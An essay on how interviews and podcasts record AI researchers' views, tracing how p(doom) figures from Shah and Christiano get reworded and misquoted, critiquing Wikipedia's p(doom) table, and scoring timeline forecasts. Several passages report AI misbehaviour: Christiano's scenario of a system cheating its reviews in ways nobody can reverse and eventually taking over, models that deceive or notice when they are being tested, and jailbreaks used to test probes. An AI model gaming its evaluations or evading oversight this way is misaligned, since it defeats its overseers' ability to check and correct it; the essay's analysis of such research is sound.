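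An interview is much better than a rumour, even when every argument in it is old, because it ties the view to a named person, a date and a set of reasons that critics can answer. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* answered one such interview with 80 minutes of video from two sessions of a reading group.

Garfinkel's written versions of the argument were less complete than the interview. He had linked to two shorter slide decks and to a draft on sudden takeoff, which was more detailed but covered only part of the same material. A commenter on the long reply knew that he had been writing up more of the argument but not whether he was still working on it. People who wanted to know how his views had developed since then got the answer from another podcast, Hear This Idea (2023), which invited him on largely to ask about that.

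### Neel Nanda's change of mind

In papers, researchers usually show a change of mind by publishing something different, without explaining what they used to think. In July 2025, Neel Nanda gave Wiblin a much fuller account of his own change of mind. Nanda runs a team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand how an AI model produces its answers by studying the numbers inside it.

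Nanda had entered the field four or five years earlier, after hearing that neural networks were black boxes that nobody could understand, which he found extremely depressing. Then he came across work by Chris Olah, later his boss at Anthropic, who had found individual neurons in image models that responded to curves or to pictures of Donald Trump. Nanda went on to study a small model trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. By examining its numbers, he worked out that it had learned an elegant method using Fourier transforms and trig identities (the published transcript says "triggered entities", presumably a transcription error). He thought researchers might be able to understand everything important that happens inside a model.

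Nanda summed up the change since then as a move from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". Interpretability had produced useful tools, but models had turned out too messy for anyone to understand completely. He had given up on understanding a model so thoroughly that no unexplained part could conceal deception. He didn't think any other method could guarantee that a model wasn't deceptive either, and compared this to guaranteeing that a particular human will never betray you.

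Nanda recalled thinking from the start that there was "a good chance this fails" and that the possible benefit was worth the risk. Wiblin's written summary of the episode describes a shift away from hoping that the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models, and readers may exaggerate that shift if they assume Nanda had expected to succeed. He described it as going from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal". He was worried enough about being misunderstood to add that he didn't want people to give up on the field or massively cut investment in it.

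That May, before the interview, Nanda had already argued in a LessWrong post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that interpretability couldn't provide the assurance some people wanted from it. In the interview, he added mostly autobiography: what had drawn him to the field, which results had impressed him, and how large a bet he had thought he was making.

Nanda wrote about the change again at the end of November, in two posts on how his team now chose its work. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk from the next day, presents them. By then his personal story had become the team's research policy, which was to test ideas on current models using proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for a real safety goal. His example was work at Anthropic on a Claude Sonnet model's ability to tell when someone is testing it, where simply adjusting the model's internal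 activity worked better than more complicated methods. The posts explain what the team does, but the interview is more useful for finding out why Nanda once believed in something more ambitious, and how strongly.

### What a follow-up question can do

Wiblin had also read about an experiment by Nanda and his colleagues before they met. He asked whether it was right that probes, the simplest tool in the field, could detect harmful intentions in an AI 99.9 per cent of the time. "I think what you just said is technically true," Nanda replied, but he warned that the claim would impress people more than it should.

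He then explained the limits of the claim. A probe is a simple statistical test for a particular piece of information in a model's internal numbers. In the experiment, users asked for something harmful, such as hate speech, and wrapped the request in a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to comply when it would normally refuse. The probe detected that the model had recognised the request as harmful, even when the model went on to help. Because the harmful intention was the user's, the result didn't show that a probe can catch a model that is plotting something. It was also unclear how well the probes would hold up, because attackers had had little opportunity to try to fool them.

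In the published transcript, the heading above this exchange is still "Probes can cheaply detect harmful intentions in AIs", which is the reading Nanda rejects in his answer. Anyone who skims the headings, or searches for a sentence to quote, will probably miss the correction and come away with Wiblin's version. The result was already in writing, and the interview showed how an intelligent, well-prepared reader had misunderstood it. Nanda would have had little reason to explain the difference at such length if Wiblin had got it right.

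Filan is good at this kind of question because he knows the technical work. He once got Christiano to withdraw an objection within about a minute. The objection was to a common way of dividing the alignment problem, which is to first make sure that a system behaves well in the situations it is trained on, then make sure that it still behaves well in different ones. Christiano didn't think the division quite worked, because a system might decide to start killing people only once in every quadrillion decisions. That could happen in the kind of situation it was trained on, and the developers would have missed it only because it was so rare.

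Filan suggested that this depends on what "the training situations" means. Christiano's rare disaster is one of them if the phrase covers every case that could have come up in training, but not if it covers only the cases that did. The division works on the second reading, and Christiano accepted it on those terms, saying, "Yeah, so I guess maybe that is fair." A paper on the subject would probably have started from the repaired definition, and its readers wouldn't have learned that an expert had found the usual wording confusing.

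Sometimes an interviewer's question draws out an assumption and the guest stands by it. Christiano had argued that companies will respond to each misbehaving AI by judging its successors over a longer period. If a system fakes its results for the week, it will look bad a month later, so developers will start to penalise anything that looks bad after a month. Each fix works, but none changes the system's goal of getting a good score, so it still has a reason to cheat in any way that nobody will ever be able to reverse. Filan asked why people would do something "so transparently silly".

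Christiano answered that it might not look silly. If systems have never done serious harm, and people would expect to discover any harm within five years, then trusting a system that cares about its five-year review seems reasonable. His argument therefore depends on the last, fatal failure looking unlike all the earlier ones, so that experience gives people no clear warning of it. That assumption is disputable, and it is easier to see in his reply to Filan than in the original argument. Filan used the same technique on Christiano's estimate of how much of humanity's potential misaligned AI would destroy, and established that the figure already included the chance that alignment succeeds.

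Hosts who don't know the literature can't easily ask such questions, and those who do may follow only the threads that interest them. Thomas Kuhn, chosen to interview the quantum physicists for Wheeler's committee, had a doctorate in physics and had just written *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In July 1962 he asked James Franck when he had first heard of Niels Bohr's model of the atom. Franck recalled reading Bohr's paper in 1916, when he was a soldier lying paralysed in a military hospital. Kuhn went back to asking whether Franck could have heard of the model before joining the army. Potters (2026) points out in *Why would you expect me to remember that?* that Kuhn never asked how the paper had reached a hospital in wartime, or whether the war had affected Franck's research.

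### What the quantum physicists had forgotten

Kuhn's project of interviewing physicists is the best available test of what scientists can say about their own work long afterwards. *Activities and Procedures* reports that Kuhn, Heilbron and colleagues held about 175 interviews with about 95 people between February 1962 and May 1964. They spent one to four weeks preparing an outline of topics for a physicist and tried to send it at least a week before the interview, hoping it would jog the physicist's memory. A few people went back to their old papers and letters.

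The results disappointed Kuhn and his colleagues. With a few important exceptions, the physicists had only scattered memories of how their theories and experiments had developed, and a well-prepared interviewer sometimes knew more about it than they did. "Memory is a sieve and not a random one," Kuhn and his colleagues concluded. Once scientists know the correct version of a theory, they tend to forget the fumbling attempts that came before it. The same physicists could talk fluently about their homes, schools and universities, and they vividly described the institutions where quantum physics developed. Kuhn hadn't been looking for that, and three decades later he still called the interviewing "frustrating as hell".

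Bohr himself provided the clearest example. His famous model of the atom explained the pattern of colours in the light that hydrogen gives off, a pattern already summarised in an equation called the Balmer formula. Kuhn and his colleague John Heilbron suspected, from hints in Bohr's letters and in his published work, that he had developed a detailed model before he saw that the formula mattered. They asked him about it several times. Bohr thought the questions "silly" and insisted that he could have done no significant work on atomic models without the formula. Documents that turned up later proved that he had. In Heilbron and Kuhn's view, physics had since discarded that kind of model so completely that he could no longer imagine having worked on one. Bohr gave his last interview the day before he died, in November 1962. (Wheeler's preface has the year as 1963, so written records aren't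 immune either.)

Podcasts on alignment mostly interview researchers while their work is still going on. Most of the physicists Kuhn interviewed were in their seventies or eighties and were discussing events more than forty years old, whose outcome everyone knew. Christiano told Filan about a problem he had been working on for the previous three to six months, and said that whether it would lead anywhere was "up in the air". He described several failed attempts, and no correct theory existed yet that could have overwritten his memory of them. Kuhn and colleagues considered letters, notebooks and papers from the time more valuable to historians than any interview they had recorded. By that standard, a podcast recorded during the research is closer to those documents than to a retrospective interview.

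A podcast interview is addressed to thousands of strangers, though, and the speaker may still need funding, staff or an employer's goodwill. Bohr had little left to gain when he gave his account of 1912 in 1962, whereas Nanda leads a team whose budget depends on people continuing to believe in interpretability. This doesn't make him insincere, and he volunteered a good deal that could have hurt his field. But people interviewed during events are more likely to be misled by what they want to happen next, while people recalling events much later are more likely to be misled by what they have learned since.

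Some guests also repeat themselves. Kuhn found that most of the physicists who talked easily had already written or lectured about the same episodes, and he could rarely get them to recall anything beyond the polished version. The historian Frederic Holmes describes the same experience in *Historians and Contemporary Scientific Biography*, and advises interviewers to learn everything already in writing so that they can recognise a repeated answer and ask for more. A researcher who appears on five podcasts in a year presumably develops a polished version much faster than Bohr's generation did, so five matching answers may amount to only one piece of evidence.

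Interviews about current work also contain plenty of recollection, which deserves the same suspicion. Filan asked Christiano how his views compared with *Superintelligence*, published seven years earlier. Christiano remembered discussing the book with Bostrom while Bostrom was writing it. It had a single chapter on futures in which many actors share power, which Christiano found strangely little because he thought most possible futures were like that. He remembered Bostrom wondering whether to cut even that chapter. The story is revealing and isn't in the book, but Christiano admitted that he hadn't read *Superintelligence* for a long time. When Filan mentioned having reread much of it the year before, Christiano joked that Filan should correct his false claims. Filan did caution that Bostrom takes great pains to explain that the space he gives a topic doesn't reflect how likely he thinks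 it is.

People's memories of what they and their friends believed can diverge within three years. In the forum discussion of his interview, Garfinkel recalled that around 2017 people in his part of the effective altruism movement had felt that the risk was very high and AGI probably close. Some had wondered whether to start a doctorate in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they finished. He added that the memory might be exaggerated, and that he was "a bit fuzzy" on what he himself had believed. The commenter who described the rumours about OpenAI had moved in similar circles but remembered only a joke by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that there would be time to finish a PhD. Shah sided with Garfinkel. Someone suggested that views might have differed between the San Francisco Bay Area and Europe. A few dated interviews from 2017 might have settled the question.

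## How a spoken probability becomes a standard figure

To interpret a quoted probability, readers need to know who gave it, when, and what question it answered, but people often leave out the question when they repeat the number. Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano each gave a rough percentage in conversation, saw it circulate, and then explained in writing what they had meant. The spoken answers, later wordings and corrections all survive, so readers can see where the meaning changed.

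### Shah's 90 per cent

On 6 August 2019 Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, talked to Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts and to Sara Haxhia, an independent researcher. His interviewers wanted to hear arguments that AI would turn out safe by default, and nobody planned to publish the conversation.

In AI Impacts' transcript *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah goes through his reasons, and Bergal then asks for his credence (the probability he would personally assign) that "by default things go well" if people like them do no extra safety research "or something like that". He answers "80 to 90%, 90%, maybe". He then says that 90% seems far too confident, because nobody can predict the future, but that it "still does feel more like 90%". Bergal tells him that is fine and asks how much the figure depends on the reasons he has given.

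AI Impacts published the transcript that October with Shah's permission. It kept the audio private so that participants could edit what they had said. By the time Bergal announced the transcript in a forum post, the figure had three wordings. Her question had been about things going well. Her post gave a 90 per cent chance that AI systems "will be safe without additional intervention". The summary above the transcript was much narrower. It gave an "extremely rough" 90 per cent chance that AI would not cause human extinction "by adversarially optimizing against humans", even if current longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future) did nothing more about it.

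Wei Dai, who later challenged Garfinkel's slide, objected in a comment that the three wordings describe different events. Humanity could survive and still end up in a terrible situation, for example if AI permanently locked in mistaken values. The chance that things go well therefore can't be higher than the chance of avoiding one particular kind of extinction, and should normally be lower. If both are 90 per cent, every other bad outcome must have zero probability, an implication Wei Dai thought "way too strong".

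Shah replied that he had meant only adversarial optimisation, in which an AI system tries to achieve one thing, humans want another, and the two come into conflict. He thought the summary's wording was the best of the three. He had also asked AI Impacts to add a note to the transcript saying he was considering only AI systems that pursue goals other than ours. Wei Dai had searched for this note but not found it, probably because it doesn't contain the phrase "adversarial optimization".

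Wei Dai also asked why Shah had answered a narrower question than the one Bergal put to him. Shah said he had answered about the risk that came to mind. He had assumed his interviewers were thinking of it too, and he had chosen his words for an "audience" of three people. He advised readers not to take the number too seriously. At another time of day, or if the question had been worded slightly differently, he might have said 80 or 95 per cent, though he doubted that he would have said 70 or 99. Those answers are chances of safety, so by his own account the risk he gave could have been anywhere from 5 to 20 per cent, a fourfold difference.

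Shah had trouble distinguishing the events even in writing, with time to think. When Wei Dai asked about catastrophes that leave people alive, Shah first said the answer could be over 90 per cent or about zero, depending on what counts as humanity's "actual" values. Wei Dai questioned the zero, and Shah realised he had instead estimated the chance of a catastrophe without adversarial optimisation. A few months later, he summarised the conversation in his newsletter and gave a 90 per cent chance that AI "would not cause x-risk", a broader claim than the wording he had just endorsed.

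Another commenter objected to Bergal's description of 90 per cent as "unusually large". Bergal had offered no evidence of what other safety researchers thought, and the commenter worried that readers would become more pessimistic merely because they believed respected people were. Bergal answered that the description reflected her impression from conversations, largely with people in the San Francisco Bay Area who were already concerned about AI.

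Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has had more time to discuss the question since 2019. Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* includes a chapter of about 24 minutes on the probability of existential risk from AI. Wiblin interviewed him again on 4 December 2025, in a recording released in 2026, and asked why he thought ordinary alignment techniques would probably prevent a catastrophe. In the transcript, which a listener reposted as *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah says he has seen no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, but enough suggestive ones to justify working on it. When Wiblin later brought up pausing AI development, Shah said of an AI takeover that "probably this will not happen".

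Wiblin summarised this as "plausible but unlikely". It sounds like the old 90 per cent put into words, but the two answers rest on different assumptions. Bergal had asked Shah to imagine that people like him did nothing more, while Wiblin asked about a world in which companies use the techniques that Shah's own team works on. "Unlikely" could also mean 2 per cent or 35. The two interviews show that Shah has stayed on the optimistic side of his field, but not whether he has become more or less optimistic. (Wiblin's summary opens with the claim that most people in AI safety disagree with Shah, and like Bergal's "unusually large" it comes without figures.)

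### Christiano's 50 per cent

Bankless interviewed Christiano in April 2023, two months after its interview with Yudkowsky. It said in its newsletter that it had asked him about the chances of "the AI alignment doom scenario playing out". In the chapter list, it titled what appears to be the same passage, about two minutes long, "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI". Christiano gave separate figures for doom and death, and Bove (2023) quotes both in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*: "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead.

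On 27 April Christiano published a post that split the question into several. He explained underneath that he had written it largely because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast.

He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, with 15 per cent for takeover by systems that humans build and 7 per cent for the case where those systems stay under control but build smarter successors that take over. He put the chance that more than half of humans die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20 per cent, 11 from a takeover and 9 from other causes such as more destructive wars. By powerful AI he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. He put the chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years at 46 per cent. This adds together the 22 per cent for takeover, the 9 per cent for mass death without one, and another 15 per cent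 for mistakes such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

These totals overlap, so adding 22, 20 and 46 would count some futures two or three times. Counting each future once gives five groups:

| What happens | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most humans survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die | 9% |
| No takeover or mass death, but the future is irreversibly damaged | 15% |
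| None of these | 54% |

The split is slightly simplified, because the figures for deaths cover only ten years and some people in the second group might die later. But it shows why Christiano needed more than one number. The first two rows make up his 22 per cent for takeover, the first and third make up his 20 per cent for mass death, and the first four make up his 46 per cent. Most humans survive in 26 of those 46 percentage points. Someone who hears "50 per cent chance of doom" and imagines everybody dying has more than doubled Christiano's estimate of mass death. Another forecaster could put all 46 per cent in the first row and have the same p(doom) as Christiano, but disagree with him about almost everything that produces it.

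Both of his spoken figures fit the written ones. The "50-50 chance of doom" is close to 46 per cent, and the range of 10 to 20 per cent for a deadly takeover includes the 11 per cent in the first row. He hadn't changed his mind between the recording and the post, but listeners had attached a number to the wrong event.

Christiano asked readers to treat all these estimates as having "0.5 significant figures". He might say 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after without having learned anything new. He added that only the 15 per cent for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his day job. He didn't recommend deferring even to that estimate, and still less to the others, including the one that became famous.

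In the comments he gave another 50 per cent, this time for the chance that human-built systems would take over if nobody tried to prevent it. He thought the meaning of "no intervention" was seriously unclear, since a company that fixes a faulty product is already intervening. Bergal's question to Shah is unclear for the same reason.

Six days after the post, on 3 May, The Independent published an article headlined "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". (Christiano had left OpenAI before it released ChatGPT.) Bove covered the same interview for Fortune that day, but put the 10 to 20 per cent in the headline. Both headlines used a number Christiano had said, but only Fortune's described the event that number referred to.

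Christiano has become more worried since then. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November he opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells's *Driverless* (2026) also quotes the definition of takeover that Christiano gave straight afterwards, in which AI systems would be in charge and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as someone trying to stop the US military.

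A week later the same thing happened to a new number. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Patel asked Christiano to estimate the risk of a takeover in the next six to twelve months. Christiano said it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He was giving an order of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is about 3%, so someone who believed 4% or 5% could honestly have said the same. The next day his answer became the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The article quotes his sentence in full and reports his next remark, that the risk would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions, but people who share a headline usually don't include the text below it.

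A new 50 per cent figure has also appeared, which seems to be the "coin flip" from Christiano's lectures. The headline of EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) puts a three-year limit on it and makes it conditional on AI companies failing to take proactive steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases it as a 50 per cent chance that things "end disastrously" if development continues as fast as possible, with no time limit. Ending disastrously is broader than a takeover, so within a few days the estimate had two wordings, as Shah's had.

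### Thirty-nine numbers in one column

Wikipedia's article on p(doom) has a table of named people and their estimates, which journalists, readers and academic papers use as a reference. The version of 5 December 2026 had 39 rows. Christiano's row gives 50 per cent, dated 3 May 2023, the day of the Independent's headline. A footnote adds the estimates from his post but mislabels his 20 per cent for the death of most humans as "human extinction". He was partly to blame, because his post itself calls the 9 per cent for deaths without a takeover "additional extinction probability". He admitted in the comments that he had been imprecise.

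Many of the table's figures were spoken. Fifteen rows link directly to a recording of the named person in conversation or answering questions, or to the recording's page or transcript. These are the rows for Scott Aaronson, Sam Altman, Vitalik Buterin, Andrew Critch, Destiny, Duvenaud, Fridman, Hassabis, Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo, David Krueger, Connor Leahy, William MacAskill, Benjamin Mann and Zvi Mowshowitz. The rows for Buterin, Critch, Destiny and Duvenaud link to Doom Debates.

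The count would fall to 13 without Hinton, who was answering questions at a recorded Q&A, and Fridman, who mentioned his own figure while interviewing Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. It would rise to 17 if second-hand reports were included, because Christiano's row cites a newspaper report of a podcast and Roman Yampolskiy's cites an article about his appearance on Fridman's show. By any of these counts, at least a third of the table comes from conversation.

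The table has worse references than interviews. About half of the 15 links go to the right moment in the recording or transcript, and the row for Destiny gives the time to the second. Eight other rows appear to rest on two 2023 press articles, in Fast Company and The New York Times, which leaves the reader a step further from what the person said.

Some of the dates are misleading. The row for Shane Legg is dated 23 May 2025, when an editor looked up the page, but Legg gave the answer in 2011, in the written Q&A on LessWrong. Two other rows have the same fault. Marc Andreessen's estimate is dated June 2024, although it comes from a New Yorker article published that March, and Mann's is dated two days after the podcast it cites. Only the error in Legg's row matters much, because it makes a view from before modern language models look like a response to them. Nine more rows have no date.

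The table gives Legg's figure without its date or its original meaning. The LessWrong questioner had asked about human extinction from badly done AI. Legg said the answer depended on the period, and that he didn't know the probability of extinction within about a year of human-level AI. It might be 5 per cent or 50, and he doubted that anybody had a good estimate. The table lists this as "c. 5–50%", which looks like a range he had worked out.

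The table gives Holden Karnofsky's p(doom) as 10 to 90 per cent, but the passage in the footnote is about other people's estimates. In 2022, discussing a scenario in which developers build transformative AI very soon, he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of a takeover below 10 per cent or above 90. His own estimate presumably lay somewhere in between, but the table presents the limits of what he considered reasonable as his forecast.

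Thirteen rows have notes explaining the figure, and the notes show that the figures have little in common. Only four of the notes give a period. One figure is for extinction by 2100, one for extinction within a decade, one for the next hundred years, and Christiano's for the ten years after powerful AI. Geoffrey Irving's 50 per cent assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. Aaronson's 5 to 50 per cent covers every way humans might doom themselves in which AI plays some causal part. Yoshua Bengio's 20 per cent is based partly on a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI or people then turn it against humanity. Multiplying those two chances gives more than 25 per cent, so he must have allowed for something else or rounded down.

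Hinton is the only person with two figures, 10 to 20 per cent "all things considered" and more than 50 per cent as an "independent impression". The higher figure comes from his own reasoning, and the lower one also gives weight to colleagues who disagree with him. Both are honest answers to "what do you think the risk is?", and quoting only one can make him sound either moderate or desperate. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to extinction risk, quotes his 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and then his "more than 50%", without explaining how he could hold both views. It dates the higher figure to a Q&A in April 2024. The table cites a Q&A video posted that June, which may well be of the same event.

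Duvenaud's row has the 85 per cent from the title of his Doom Debates episode and nothing from his later conversation with Wiblin.

The table has rows for a political streamer, two technology journalists and a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, but none for Shah, who runs one of the largest alignment teams in the industry and whose figure of 90 per cent had been public for seven years. An editor can only add people who have given a number in public, and presumably looks first for famous people and striking numbers. The table also can't easily show that somebody's view has changed. Christiano gave 50 per cent in 2023 as the chance of an irreversibly damaged future, and 50 per cent in 2026 as the chance of a takeover if developers don't slow down. If an editor replaced the first figure with the second, only the date in the table would change.

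### What a fixed question finds

Wei Dai ended his criticism of Shah's figure by hoping that some organisation would run a careful survey to make such estimates easy to compare. AI Impacts had already surveyed AI researchers in 2016, and it ran a much larger survey in 2023. In one question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity, within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 14.4 per cent.

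The people in Wikipedia's table are far more worried than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Their median estimate is 20 per cent, four times the survey's median, and their mean is 36 per cent. These figures exclude Altman and Hassabis, whose entries say only "more than 0". For the other 37 people, they use the middle of each range, the stated limit where a row says "more than" or "less than", and the lower of Hinton's two estimates. It makes little sense to average answers to so many different questions, and the results are no guide to the actual risk, but they roughly match the impression a reader will get from skimming the column.

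Much of the difference must come from who is on the list. People who think the risk is negligible have less reason to discuss it for two hours, and hosts have less reason to invite them. The survey is a better guide to opinion in the profession. It isn't necessarily a better guide to the risk, because many respondents may have thought about the question for only a minute, while Christiano and Shah have spent years on it.

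Wording still affects the answers when a survey uses a fixed question. AI Impacts gave other respondents a version with no time limit, and their median was again 5 per cent. A third group was asked specifically about humans being unable to control advanced AI and suffering extinction or disempowerment as a result. Their median was 10 per cent, even though the second group's question covered that outcome and others. Describing a particular way for things to go wrong seems to make it feel more likely. A podcast host who spends an hour on takeover scenarios before asking for a p(doom) could easily have the same effect on a guest, but listeners would have no results from other wordings to reveal it, as the survey does.

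### Whether to give a number at all

Critics of p(doom) first object that the term is ambiguous. Some call it useless as a measure of risk and think that people who state a p(doom) are mainly signalling that they belong to a group that has thought seriously about the subject. Others worry that the jargon puts off the general public.

In the thread about his 90 per cent, Shah pointed out a less obvious problem, which is that the figures can be a poor guide to which researchers share a view of AI. Judging by their figures, he and the philosopher MacAskill disagreed widely about the risk from AI. When they talked it through, they found they agreed on most things and differed mainly in how they combined the considerations into one figure. Shah expected to have more in common with MacAskill than with a random safety researcher who also said 90 per cent.

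Christiano defended numbers only as a way to communicate what he believed, and he didn't claim to have a model that produced them. Words are worse in these cases. A listener can't tell from Christiano's "high risk" and "meaningful risk" whether he means 10 per cent or 60, and Shah's "probably" rules out very little. In 2019, Shah said that he might have answered 80 or 95 but not 70 or 99. That range conveys his uncertainty more honestly than a bare 90 and is much more informative than "plausible but unlikely".

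Numbers also let readers catch mistakes. Wei Dai's objection worked only because Shah had given a number. If Shah had said that AI would probably be fine, the three wordings would have looked compatible and nobody would have asked which risk he meant.

Readers can sometimes use a speaker's figures to work out an opinion he hasn't stated. Shah told Bergal that if AI went from below human level to vastly superhuman within about a week, he would put the chance of doom at 70 per cent or more, though he trusted that figure even less than his others. The risk from such a jump can't exceed his overall risk, which was about 10 per cent, so his figures imply that he gave the jump at most about a one in seven chance (0.10 divided by 0.70). This estimate is only as reliable as his guesses, but it is more useful than knowing that Shah is an optimist, because a reader who thinks a sudden jump is more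 likely than that has found a specific point on which to disagree with him.

The same approach helps explain some rows in Wikipedia's table. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is listed at 12 per cent and Christiano at 50. Most of that gap comes from Christiano's worry about futures in which people survive but have ruined their prospects for good. As a commenter on Christiano's post noticed, Buterin told Shapira that he saw at least a 9 per cent chance of extinction by 2050. Extinction by then therefore makes up at least three quarters of Buterin's figure, while the death of most humans makes up less than half of Christiano's. Their figures for mass death are 9 and 20 per cent, roughly a factor of two apart. Even that comparison is loose, because the periods differ and killing more than half of humanity isn't the same as killing everyone.

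How precise a number needs to be depends on its use. One commenter on Bergal's post observed that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is plenty to motivate someone to work on AI safety, and Shah has spent his career on a risk he thinks probably won't materialise. That decision would hardly change if the true figure were 5 or 20 per cent. It could easily change if the figure were the less than 0.01 per cent that the table gives for Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and no choice of definition is likely to close a gap that large. "More like 10 than 1" is precise enough for deciding whether to work on AI safety, but not for ranking 39 people by how worried they are, or for concluding that a researcher who said 20 per cent in one interview and 15 in the next has become more hopeful.

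A commenter suggested to Christiano that, since his answers varied from day to day, he could report their average or usual range. A guest can do that in one sentence, as Shah did. A host who wants a number others can use could ask for the range right after the guest gives an estimate.

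## How spoken forecasts of dates are compared and scored

Forecasts of dates should be easier to check than probabilities of doom, because the dates eventually arrive, but people often compare dates for different events. In the autumn of 2023 Christiano gave Patel a 40 per cent chance that AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure around the sun that captures most of its light, by 2040. Patel replied that this seemed longer than the timeline he had heard that August from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei had been talking about a chatbot that could pass for an educated person during an hour's conversation. Patel assumed that superhuman AI would follow soon after the chatbot, although Amodei had told him that things get "a little murky" after that point.

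### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

Anyone who wants to score a forecast needs six things:

- the speaker's exact words, from the recording or a checked transcript
- the date of the recording, because "in three years" counts from then and not from the release
- an event defined clearly enough that two strangers would agree on whether it had happened
- a deadline
- a probability
- a way to decide the outcome, such as a test, a dataset or a named judge

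The usual measure for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and one who says 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

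When forecasts are scored by squared error, where lower is better, a guest gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Suppose she thinks something is 70 per cent likely. If she says 70 per cent, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 100 per cent, she expects to score 0 seven times in ten and 1 three times in ten, for an average of 0.30. A single score is weak evidence of her skill, though, since events she calls 70 per cent likely should fail to happen three times in ten. Judging her skill takes dozens of forecasts, and few podcast guests have made that many with a deadline and a probability.

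### Christiano's Dyson sphere

In his notes to *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, a 2023 interview, Patel advertises a discussion of why Christiano has "relatively modest timelines (40% by 2040, 15% by 2030)". He doesn't name the event, and most readers will presumably think of AGI. The question in the interview was about a Dyson sphere, which Christiano found a slightly odd way to put it. He took it to mean roughly a billion times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

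In his view, AI would have to be doing human jobs about two years before anyone could build such a thing. He must therefore have thought the chance of AGI by 2030, meaning AI that can do people's jobs, was higher than 15 per cent.

"By 2030" could mean the start of that year or the end. Christiano made clear in passing that he meant the start when he said in the autumn of 2023 that six years and three months was not a lot of time, since that period would end at the beginning of January 2030.

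The probabilities are less firm. Christiano said at once that he was repeating figures from six or nine months earlier that he hadn't revisited. Patel asked how a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI within four years could lead to only 40 per cent by 2040. Christiano replied that all these numbers were "pretty made up", that the ones he had just used would suggest something like 60 per cent, and that he had no idea which he would endorse on reflection. The machine-made transcript has "decimal sphere" instead of "Dyson sphere" where he gives the 60 per cent figure, so a reader who searches for "Dyson" will find the 40 and may miss the 60.

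If AI can build the sphere by 2040, the first figure scores 0.36 and the second 0.16, and if it can't, the scores swap. The 2030 forecast will score 0.02 if the answer is no and 0.72 if it is yes. None of these forecasts can be settled yet. Christiano thought that a sphere by 2030 would probably require AI to be doing human jobs within three or four years of the interview, a deadline that falls between this autumn and late 2027. There is also no agreed way to tell whether an AI can build a Dyson sphere before it has made substantial progress on one. The figures are a poor guide to what Christiano thinks now, given his recent warnings about a takeover within the next year.

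### Amodei's educated human

In August 2023 Patel asked Amodei when to expect "something kind of human level". In the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript, Amodei first says that it depends on the threshold. A model that seems like a generally well-educated human to someone who talks to it for an hour or so "could happen in two or three years", he said, unless companies or governments slowed progress for safety. He suspected that this model would not yet threaten humanity's survival, and it might also be unable to take over most AI research or seriously change how the economy works. Earlier in the conversation he had said he suspected that all such thresholds would come within a few years.

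That gives an event and a latest date, August 2026, but no probability. Later in the interview, Amodei said of his two-to-three-year warnings that the chance "could be 50-50", but by then he was discussing dangerous uses of AI. If the figure did apply here, his forecast would score 0.25 whether or not the event happened.

Patel returned to the forecast in early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He recalled Amodei saying that "we should expect" such systems in three years, and told him, "You were right." Patel had turned Amodei's original "could" into a firm prediction, and Amodei did not correct him. Patel added that he still felt unsatisfied, because he had expected a system like that to automate large parts of white-collar work. He had already asked about this in 2023, and Amodei had answered that someone of average ability doesn't much speed up the thousand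 best experts in a field, and that businesses take a long time to fit a new tool into their work.

Patel's verdict is fair for ordinary conversation, and models have improved a lot since he gave it. But he and Amodei never agreed on a test. A test is much harder to pass when a judge spends the hour trying to catch the model out than when a person just chats with it, and Amodei described something closer to a chat.

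### Ninety per cent of the code

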